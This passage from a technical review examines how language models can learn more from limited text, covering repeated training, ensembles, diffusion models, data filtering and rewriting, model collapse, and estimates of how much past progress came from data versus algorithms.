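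These methods use a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, following the paper's rule for ensembles, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with plenty of text would have used that compute for a single pass over about 21 billion tokens. That is 28 times the 750 million tokens that the baseline, which could also repeat its text, would have needed to match the ensemble. These methods therefore make sense only when more text is unavailable or very expensive.

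The finished model can be small. The researchers used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size and needed an eighth of the compute to run. Even text from a single model helped when used to train a fresh copy of that model. The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the gain came from learning more from the same information. Many other synthetic datasets do add outside information, because the model that generates them was trained on far more text than the model that learns from them.

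The best ensemble also scored 9% higher on average than the best baseline model on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. For mathematics, the paper claims a 17.5-fold saving in data. Starting from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, an ensemble of eight models trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the run on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings, while the ensemble also used a smaller batch size (fewer tokens per update), which alone had raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. With equally good settings, the model trained on the full dataset might well have scored higher than the ensemble.

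### Tuning, time and cheaper ensembles

Later work has mostly refined this recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that the law of Lovelace and colleagues predicts that the best achievable loss on 100 million tokens will start to rise once the compute budget passes roughly 10^19 FLOP. More compute should never make the best result worse, since a developer can always leave some of it unused. The prediction is wrong because the law was fitted with fixed training settings, while the best settings change with scale. From a search over 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and epochs, they estimated that the best weight decay grows by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles and by about 32% when the model doubles in size, and falls by about 45% when the amount of text doubles.

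With settings chosen by these rules, and with ensembles, the loss kept falling as compute increased. The older recipe's loss bottomed out at 3.35 with 10^19 FLOP. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, a perplexity 14% lower than the older recipe's best. The rules held up on runs with up to 12 times the compute of those used to fit them, though the datasets were tiny by current standards.

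Time is another obstacle. Each of the many small updates in a training run starts from the result of the last, so extra processors cannot shorten a long sequence of them. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best result with unlimited compute can require so many sequential updates that the run could not finish by any realistic deadline. It also found that batch size, which earlier studies had mostly left alone, matters a lot for what repeated text can achieve. Each repeat was more useful when the text was cut into training sequences at different points in every epoch, so that the model never saw quite the same sequence twice.

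Some of this research grew out of Slowrun, a contest that gives entrants 100 million tokens and unlimited compute. Baron and colleagues based their training setup on it. Training every member of an ensemble from scratch, as Kim and colleagues did, would take too much compute for a frontier model. *q0* (2026) tries to reduce the compute by saving snapshots of a model at several points in one training run and using them as the members. Each snapshot learns partly from the one before. *q0* also learns how much weight to give each member instead of averaging them equally.

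### Diffusion models and the value of noise

Some researchers think the diffusion models described in the previous section would make better use of repeated text. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a document trains it on the same predictions. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, which differ on each pass, using the text on both sides of each gap.

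In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), repeated training on 100 million tokens cut the loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for autoregressive ones. The diffusion models ended with the lower loss, though the percentages exaggerate the difference because diffusion models start from a higher loss after a single pass. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, report the same crossover in larger runs. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes (1.5 trillion tokens), and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one. The crossover came later with more or better data and earlier with larger models, which fits the idea that diffusion models resist overfitting.

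Studies disagree about whether diffusion itself causes the advantage. Ni and colleagues tried adding noise to the inputs and parameters of autoregressive models, which helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead reports experiments in which most of the benefit came from randomly dropping input tokens, and autoregressive models with that kind of noise and suitable weight decay did as well as diffusion models or better.

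The work on weight decay makes the second explanation seem more likely. Ni and colleagues gave both kinds of model matched settings, which may not have been the best ones for each. Kim and colleagues found that autoregressive models trained on repeated text needed 30 times the standard weight decay, so a comparison near the standard value would have put them at a disadvantage. Under either explanation, the model learns more from its text by working through many altered versions of it, which takes extra compute.

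### Training on a child's quota of words

BabyLM limits both the amount of text and how many times a model may train on it. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), researchers started the contest in 2023 to see how well a model can do with a developmentally realistic number of words. The two English tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. The 2026 rules cap the words shown to the model during training at ten times the size of the dataset (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Paraphrases count toward this cap, as repeats do. Because teams can't make a hundred passes over the data, BabyLM is a stricter test of learning methods than Slowrun.

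Four editions of the contest have not produced a breakthrough. On 8 September 2026, the leading entry in the smaller track, built by an automated research system at Zhejiang University, had an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from any other team had 41.80. The overall score mixes language tasks with measures of how closely the model resembles human readers and learners, so it isn't a percentage of human ability. The leading entries learned a good deal of grammar from ten million words, but almost no physical common sense. They scored 67 to 73 on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing gives 50, and 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5.

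### The gap between people and models

Children clearly learn more than this from a modest amount of language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour and has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, 50,000 to about a million times as many. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from language models.

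The raw ratio is not quite a like-for-like comparison, because a frontier model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and no person learns all of that from 200 million tokens. Patel's other examples avoid this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life as training. He adds that a trained programmer can pick up another language without a hundred different teachers, whereas AI developers still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill they want a model to learn.

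The experiments on limited text give a rough idea of how much of the gap known methods could close. Kim and colleagues happened to use 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a lifetime up to adulthood. Even with unlimited model size and ensembles, they estimated a loss of 3.17, which their baseline would have reached with about a billion tokens, or 5.17 times as many. Since that baseline already repeated its text, one could also credit it with the 16-fold ceiling on repetition, which makes the total saving about 80-fold compared with a single pass. This estimate is generous, since the ceiling ignores overfitting, and it still leaves a 600-fold gap at the low end of Patel's range.

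Critics of the comparison reply that people do not start from nothing, and that a teenager learning to drive is like a pretrained model being fine-tuned. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much adults rely on earlier experience. When the researchers changed a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys no longer looked like what they were, the time people needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Language models also learn quickly once they have a good foundation, and can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in their input. But they lose what they learned this way once the input is gone, and permanent learning through training remains slow.

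Evolution may have supplied part of the foundation. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, though at two bits for each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs it is closer to 0.75. The parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome therefore can't hold as much knowledge as a trained model, but it could still encode a compact design that makes learning much faster, such as a particular pattern of wiring or a set of drives that direct a child's attention. Patel suspects that evolution found something like good training settings and loss functions. In an AI system, those would be part of the model recipe, not the data.

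Another reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Koch and colleagues, in a 2006 study of guinea-pig retinas, estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the waking hours of the first 12 years, allowing for the overlap between the eyes, that is about 300 terabytes. A text dataset of 40 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes per token, takes up 80 terabytes, so measured in bits, the child may have received more data than the model. Patel counts the same experience as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would be far less than the model's. The two estimates differ so much because they depend on how much of the visual stream one treats as redundant.

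People born blind provide a natural test of whether this stream of sensory data explains human learning. They miss almost all of the visual data, yet they reach the same general intelligence as everyone else, apart from tasks that depend on sight. Deaf people who communicate through signing and reading do too, although Patel estimates that they take in far fewer than 200 million words. Deafblind people can also become fully competent adults, with touch as their main channel. If the volume of sensory data made people learn efficiently, losing over 90% of it should severely impair general reasoning. Some physical experience may still be essential, since all these people can touch, move and act.

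The size of the brain is another possible explanation. It has around 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts current frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do need less text, but the standard scaling law caps the saving at about a factor of ten. That cap may not hold for enormous models trained in the right way, because researchers fitted the law to models trained with settings meant for abundant text. Kim and colleagues partly tested this by training models up to 140 times larger than the compute-optimal size for their text, with settings tuned for each. The limit for a single model was a saving of a factor of 2.29 over their baseline. Nobody has tried a ratio of parameters to words close to the brain's ratio of synapses to words.

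People may also get more from each experience by planning and imagining. Some game-playing systems do this by learning to predict how the game responds to their actions and then practicing on the predictions. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did very badly on some games that reward patient exploration, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored about 100 against roughly 70,000 for people. Imagined practice is another way to use compute in place of data, and probably a much better one than rereading. No one has yet built a general version that would let a language model learn a trade from a few weeks of experience.

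Most of these explanations concern the learner, since inherited biases, a larger network and practice in imagination would all count as changes to the model recipe or the amount of compute. Only the sensory explanation concerns the data, and the abilities of blind and deafblind people are evidence against it. Children's success shows that some learning method can reach adult competence on 200 million tokens of language plus ordinary experience, but today's methods might not, even with a perfect dataset of that size. The BabyLM entries and the ensembles of Kim and colleagues suggest that a transformer trained on about as much language as a child receives is still a weak model.

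The human gap therefore measures how much learning algorithms could improve, and doesn't estimate what a perfect dataset would add to current algorithms. The interactive part of childhood might still matter for data. Children choose what to look at, ask about what they don't understand and find out at once when they are wrong, and a transcript of everything a child heard would lose all of this. An RL environment can respond to the learner, which text of any quality can't do.

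## Gains from selecting, cleaning and rewriting text

Besides using extra compute on a fixed body of text, developers can improve the text by choosing which documents to keep, cleaning them, or having a model rewrite them. Curating web text usually takes four steps: extracting the text from pages, removing duplicates, scoring the remaining documents with a classifier, and mixing in text from other sources.

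### From web page to training set

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest, DCLM, in which entrants change only the training data. They fixed the model recipe at five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. They supplied a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments to build a first dataset, DCLM-Baseline. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. Small runs were a good guide to larger ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter models across ten curation methods.

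The first step, extraction, made a surprisingly large difference. Most earlier public datasets used the ready-made text version of each page that Common Crawl provides. Li and colleagues instead extracted the text from the original HTML with stricter programs. This raised the CORE score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to between 24.1 and 24.5. At the same scale, the best classifier later added 2.7 points.

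The DCLM team compared two methods of removing duplicates and found them within 0.2 points of each other. Later work showed that duplicates carry useful information. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, started from DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many duplicates because the DCLM team had removed them only within separate portions of the dataset. They cut the dataset down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version.

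| How the text was cut down | CORE |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop all copies of a document together | 34.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 |
| Sample at random from the original | 44.4 |
| Keep only documents with at least seven copies, then remove duplicates | 45.8 |

Training on many copies of the same document clearly hurts. But widely copied documents tend to be good, so the last method did best even though it discarded over 96% of the documents. A random sample is also more likely to include widely copied documents, but it rarely includes the same one twice.

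For the third step, Li and colleagues got the best results from fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of the pool. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, this raised CORE from 27.5 without ranking to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6, and ranking pages by how likely other pages were to link to them gave 26.1. Keeping a smaller share of the pool also helped. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, keeping the top 10% gave 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

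Mixing in Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange helped only the weaker datasets. It raised C4's CORE score by 2.2 points but lowered DCLM-Baseline's by 1.2. CORE mostly tests language understanding, so it hardly measures the coverage gained by adding code and mathematics. The organizers added both when they trained their final model, because models trained on DCLM-Baseline alone did poorly on them.

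FineWeb-Edu, another dataset from 2024, relied on a language model's judgment of quality. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters graded 450,000 documents for educational value, a small model learned to imitate the grades, and filtering by its scores cut a corpus of 15 trillion tokens to about 1.3 trillion. In the Hugging Face post *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), Maximilian Idahl puts the gain at a factor of 7.9, because 38 billion filtered tokens matched the result of 300 billion baseline tokens.

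The DCLM team trained 7-billion-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The DCLM-Baseline model scored 44.1 on CORE with 0.14 trillion tokens, and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 41.9 with twice as many, so at that scale a token of DCLM-Baseline was worth more than two of FineWeb-Edu. The final DCLM model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. The two models also had different training recipes, so that ratio doesn't measure the gain from data alone.

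### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have mostly tried to keep more of the good text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's pipeline that deletes bad lines from a document instead of discarding the whole document, as earlier pipelines did. It kept 50 billion tokens from one crawl, while the DCLM pipeline kept 40 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 39 billion of these tokens to reach the score it got from 60 billion DCLM tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5.

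The *FLUX* experiments also show that the steps' effects depend on each other. With 530-million-parameter models, removing duplicates without applying the rule-based quality filters raised the average score by 0.5 points, applying the filters without removing duplicates raised it by 1.2, and doing both raised it by 4.2. Measuring a step in isolation can therefore badly misstate its contribution to a full pipeline.

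The largest reported multipliers all compare new data with a weak baseline.

| Data | Compared with | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Its less filtered baseline | 7.9 |
| Apple team's benchmark-based selection (2025) | Unfiltered web text | 4.7 |
| BeyondWeb, rewritten web pages (2025) | Raw web text | 7.7 |
| *FLUX* (2026) | DCLM-Baseline | 1.5 |

The figures for FineWeb-Edu and BeyondWeb come from Idahl, who warns that multipliers from different studies may not be comparable. They also cannot be multiplied together, because the methods remove some of the same junk. A developer who already uses well-filtered text should expect a gain closer to the one in the last row than the one in the first.

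### Why selection can beat a power law

In a scaling law, the reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of data, so each improvement takes many more examples than the last. Random examples lose value because most repeat what the model has already learned. Suppose a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 from numbers labeled "above" or "below". After n random numbers, the gap that contains the cutoff is about 2/n wide on average. If each number instead falls in the middle of the remaining gap, the gap halves every time. Ten such numbers narrow the gap to 1/1024, which would take about 2,000 random numbers.

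*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for pruning, which means discarding examples from an existing dataset. In its theory, a linear classifier learns from random points labeled by another linear classifier, the teacher. A perfect pruning score ranks the points by their distance from the teacher's boundary, and the developer keeps the closest, which are the hardest to classify. If the developer keeps the same fraction of the dataset at every size, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to a power law. If the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the dataset grows, the error falls exponentially or faster with the number of examples kept.

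The pool must grow faster than the set the developer keeps. In the cutoff example, the nearest number on each side of the cutoff is all the useful information in the pool, but with a pool of n numbers these two are still about 2/n apart. Perfect pruning therefore saves training compute but doesn't reduce the amount of raw data someone has to collect and score.

Real scores are much less effective, because a developer doesn't know the teacher's boundary and has to estimate it with a trial model. If the estimate is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the error follows a power law again. Which examples to keep also depends on the size of the pool. Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping the easy examples works better when the pool is small, since a model has to learn the basics before it can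 use exceptions.

Of ten pruning scores tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the best could discard only about 20% of the images without lowering accuracy. That reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.25, far from an exponential saving, although ImageNet had already been carefully selected. Pruning saved more in fine-tuning, where a model pretrained on a larger image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs, to match the result of fine-tuning on all of it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that pruning by score generally fails when it keeps 30% or less of the data and so cannot beat the power law.

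DCLM can gain from keeping only the top 10% because a web crawl is very different from a set of exam questions, and a filter can bring the training text closer to the test. This shift probably accounts for most of the gain from web filters. The theory of pruning doesn't cover this shift because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, in which case pruning can only remove redundancy.

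### Strict filters and large compute budgets

A strict filter leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this trade-off with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. A popular filter kept about 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. In a run that processed 128 million samples, training on the filtered data gave an average accuracy 7.5 points higher than training on the full pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair around 35 times, the unfiltered pool was better.

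The researchers described the error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where a more negative b means that error falls faster as samples are added. For the best tenth of the pool b was −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. They assumed that repetition moves b toward zero, so that after k passes it becomes b × (1/2)^(k/τ), where τ is the number of passes that halves it. After four passes, the model learned less per sample from the best tenth than from fresh examples in the fourth-best tenth. By their fitted curves, the best choice was the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

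The same switch appears in an example with text. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of web text, where each token in the best tenth is worth three average tokens and those in the best 30% are worth two on average. If repeated text loses value according to the Hugging Face team's formula in the previous section, the three choices are worth the following numbers of fresh, average tokens, in trillions.

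| Tokens trained on | Best 10% | Best 30% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | **0.3** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 trillion | **2.3** | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 trillion | 4.5 | **5.6** | 3.7 |
| 20 trillion | 4.8 | 9.5 | **11.8** |

Text that passes the strict filter is at first worth three times as much as unfiltered text. But repetition can multiply the value of the best tenth's 0.1 trillion tokens by at most 16, so they can never be worth more than 0.1 × 3 × 16 = 4.8 trillion unfiltered tokens. Keeping the best 30% becomes better than keeping the best 10% at about 2.2 trillion training tokens, or 22 passes over the best tenth. With a crawl ten times larger, this would happen at 22 trillion, so the right strictness depends on how much the developer trains relative to the supply of good text. The formula ignores overfitting, so a real developer should probably switch earlier.

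Two experiments with language models seem to disagree about the trade-off between stricter filtering and more text. Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with the dataset it was filtered from, which is ten times larger and more loosely filtered. Ten passes over the smaller dataset gave better results than one pass over the larger one at several compute budgets, but only with stronger weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3 on the CORE benchmark. A single pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 55.0. Fang and colleagues expect looser filtering to work better when data is much scarcer than compute.

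Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found the reverse in models with 80 million active parameters. One pass over raw web text gave a lower loss than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. They think an intermediate filter would probably beat both. The two studies' results are compatible, because 32 passes over the same text do far more harm than ten. The studies also used different tests. This one measured loss on held-out text, and the other measured benchmark scores.

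Jha and colleagues found that repeating training text harms mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones. Ordinary models with 80 million parameters showed little harm from up to eight repeats. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four repeats, and by 32 they had lost their usual advantage. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including the inactive ones. Strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, put them ahead of ordinary models again even at 64 repeats, though no method fully matched fresh data. A developer of a large sparse model therefore has a reason to filter less strictly, which leaves more text to train on, or to regularize more.

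Developers can also avoid a single cutoff by repeating the best documents more often than the rest. When Fang and colleagues had plenty of text to choose from, using each top document once worked as well as using it up to four times. But when the pool was only about twice as large as the training run, steadily increasing the number of copies with quality worked best.

### Rewriting text with a model

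Rewriting can enlarge the supply of good text. A language model, called the generator, turns a web page into another form, such as a list of questions and answers. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter. For most experiments, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM data alone gave an average score of 13.77.

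The results depended heavily on the instructions given to the generator. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave a score of 13.14, worse than the unaltered DCLM text. Turning them into varied question-and-answer pairs gave 14.58, tables with a question gave 14.83, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions gave 15.31. Most of the earlier methods the team tested gave little or no improvement over DCLM.

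A larger generator hardly helped. With the word-problem instructions, Google's Gemma 3 gave scores of 13.80 at 270 million parameters, 15.31 at 1 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. SmolLM2, a small model, did better than every other family of similar size, probably because its own training had included rewriting tasks. If the gain came mainly from the generator's knowledge, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma should have given the best result, so the new form of the text seems to matter more. Some of the generator's knowledge can still end up in the rewritten pages, so rewriting is partly a kind of distillation.

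Rewriting can recover useful training text from pages that a strict filter would discard. Training only on high-quality pages from FineWeb gave a score of 11.82, and replacing half of them with rewritten low-quality pages raised it to 12.99. Rewritten high-quality pages did better still, at 14.30.

The comparison should include the generator's compute. Training the 1.2-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A 1-billion-parameter generator uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 14% of the training compute, to write the 10.5 billion rewritten tokens. A 27-billion-parameter generator would use nearly four times the training compute. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce the 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours. REWIRE, an earlier and slightly smaller dataset, took about 352,000 GPU-hours with a 70-billion-parameter generator. Mixing the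 table version of FinePhrase with original web text raised the average to 17.18.

### How much compute to spend on data

In the Hugging Face post *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl proposes that open projects spend at least 80% of their compute on selecting, rewriting and generating data. He argues that a compute multiplier of m frees a share of 1 − 1/m of the original budget, which a project can spend on data. That share is 50% for a multiplier of 2 and 83% for a multiplier of 6. Idahl finds multipliers of 6 to 9 in published projects and takes 80% as a cautious figure.

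The formula gives the most a project could spend on data and still break even, not the best amount to spend. FineWeb-Edu took about 80,000 GPU-hours including all experiments, which Idahl equates to 1.6% of a large training run. If a developer spends 1.6% of a budget on data and gets a multiplier of 7.9, the effective compute is 0.984 × 7.9, or about 7.8 times the budget. Spending 80% on data leaves 20% for training, so the multiplier would have to reach 39 to do as well. The published results show large returns from modest spending on data, but they give little evidence of what the next million GPU-hours would add.

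Some of the multipliers also don't fit his definition, which requires the model and training recipe to stay the same. He counts a factor of 6 for OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute AI2, because it matched Qwen3 32B with a sixth of the tokens, but different developers trained the two models using different recipes.

Idahl has two better arguments for spending more than FineWeb-Edu did. The first is that filtering leaves too little text for the largest runs, and rewriting or generating enough to make up the shortfall is expensive. Arcee AI, for example, used over a million GPU-hours to produce more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models. The second is that a dataset can serve several generations of models, which spreads its cost over many training runs. Both arguments depend on the scale of the project, and neither supports a fixed share of 80%.

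### Model collapse

Training on text written by models risks model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models. Suppose a fact appears in just one of a million documents. A model learns the documents perfectly and writes a million new ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of containing the fact. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a model trained only on those documents can't recover the fact. After ten rounds, the chance that the fact is gone is 84%, even though no model made a mistake. Real models also make errors and usually favor common phrasings over rare ones, so they should lose variety faster.

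The loss depends on training each model only on the previous model's output. If every round also includes the original million documents, the fact stays in the training data. Checking the output against something outside the model, such as by running generated code, can remove errors before the next model learns them, but it doesn't restore lost variety. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who repeatedly replace human text with unfiltered model output, and much less of one for those who rewrite real documents once and keep training on the originals too.

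When Niklaus and colleagues left out the original text, the score fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for word problems. They link this to the risk of collapse, but collapse builds up over several rounds and their experiment had only one. A simpler explanation is that tutorials lack some kinds of language found in ordinary web pages. Adding the original pages helped mostly on tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding.

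Low variety can also do harm within a single round. In samples of 1,000 word problems from each of two generators, every Qwen 3 document contained a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2 documents had a complete solution. Yet models trained on the SmolLM2 text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 documents began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. The team concludes that varied text matters more than consistent formatting, though SmolLM2's advantage could have other causes too.

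### How much of the gain is a better fit to the tests

Text counts as "better" if training on it raises scores on a chosen set of tests, so the most successful filters pick documents that resemble what the tests ask. When Li and colleagues trained their classifier with Wikipedia as the example of good text, a model trained on the resulting dataset scored 35.7 on CORE. The score was 41.0 when they instead used examples of instructions and answers, together with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

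The gain doesn't seem to come from leaked test questions. The DCLM team removed passages that matched questions and answers from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and the retrained model scored slightly higher on both. Niklaus and colleagues found fewer matches with test material in their rewritten text than in the original web pages.

Training text can suit a test without containing any of its questions. One of the two classifiers in *FLUX* uses the Apple team's technique of ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. It uses training questions from the same nine benchmarks on which the paper reports its results. The paper's multiplier of 1.5 therefore applies to those nine tests and may be smaller on others. On MMLU, one of the nine, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 32.1%, almost the same as the 32.0% with DCLM data.

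Rewriting has a similar effect by changing the text's format. The table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues averaged 12 benchmarks, so SQuAD alone adds about 1.6 points to the average, more than half of the typical 2.8-point gain from SmolLM2's rewritten text. On HellaSwag, the same format scored 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. They warn against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment". Answering questions about a text is a real skill, but a developer who mainly needs it could probably teach it with less compute in fine-tuning.

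The published DCLM scores allow a rough check on how broad the gains from filtering are. DCLM reports average scores on the 22 CORE tasks and on a larger set of 53 that includes them, which is enough to calculate the average on the other 31. In 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, filtering with the best classifier raised CORE by 4.1 points over RefinedWeb, an earlier filtered dataset. The average on the other 31 tasks barely changed, from about 7.7 to 7.5.

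The gain may look narrow because many of those tasks were too hard for models of that size to show any improvement. The comparison with FineWeb-Edu supports this. With 0.14 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline led by 5.4 points on CORE and by only about 1 point on the other tasks. With 0.28 trillion, it led by 7 points on CORE and by about 7.5 on the others. So a filter chosen largely for its results on easy tests produced broad gains once the models were good enough to attempt the harder ones. However, the 53 tasks are mostly short questions in English, so they can't show whether the same text would help a model write software or complete a long piece of work.

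## How much past progress came from data and how much from algorithms

Better filtering and rewriting made each token of training text more useful, but methods for building and training models improved during the same years, and newer models benefited from both. Researchers first estimated the combined effect from the results of published models. More recently, they have trained models with old and new methods and compared them to find out where the gains came from.

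### Estimates from published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured by how well they predict Wikipedia and newspaper text. Between 2014 and 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, since halving every 14 months for nine years gives a factor of about 200, and halving every 5 months gives about 3 million. Ho and colleagues also note that they never observed a gain as large as 22,000-fold between any two models in their collection.

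Epoch AI has since gathered the published estimates of this kind, which suggest that the compute needed for the same performance falls several-fold each year. Their error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to about 300-fold, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track them for long. One common method draws a line through the few models that reached the same score with less and less compute, and it has occasionally given absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year. The statistical method of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time, which Parker Whitfill argues could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

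The Epoch AI post's own best guess is that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, including gains from post-training (everything after pretraining), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would use compute about a million times more efficiently. The two models are similar enough in design that new algorithms alone can hardly account for this. The post suggests that the gain could also come from better data and from algorithms whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

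### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual algorithms with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time. They trained small transformers and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Better activation functions and position encodings saved a little, learning-rate schedules saved almost nothing, and better normalization and optimizers each saved less than a factor of 2. The separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Some of the changes presumably fix the same problems in training, so each one helps less once the others are in place.

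Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better datasets brings the total to about 76, still a factor of 290 short of 22,000. Most of the shortfall disappears once the calculation includes two changes that matter more at larger compute budgets: the switch to the transformer and a correction to how compute is split between model size and training text. Developers who followed the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 trained models that were too large on too few tokens, which wasted more compute as budgets grew. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022. The gains over an LSTM, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, are as follows.

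| Change | Multiplier | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 split | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to the 2022 split | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes tested or estimated | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Fitting a trend over time counts gains like these as steady invention, although much of the growth comes from larger budgets. The 2022 correction is also hard to classify as purely algorithms or purely data, because it changed a setting in the model recipe, but developers could follow it only if they had much more text.

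The extrapolation is too uncertain to credit data with all of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the measurements. If the transformer's advantage grows as a power of compute, an error of only 0.16 in the exponent would change the result by a factor of 6.5. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, has explained in an online discussion that the paper does not credit the whole gap to data.

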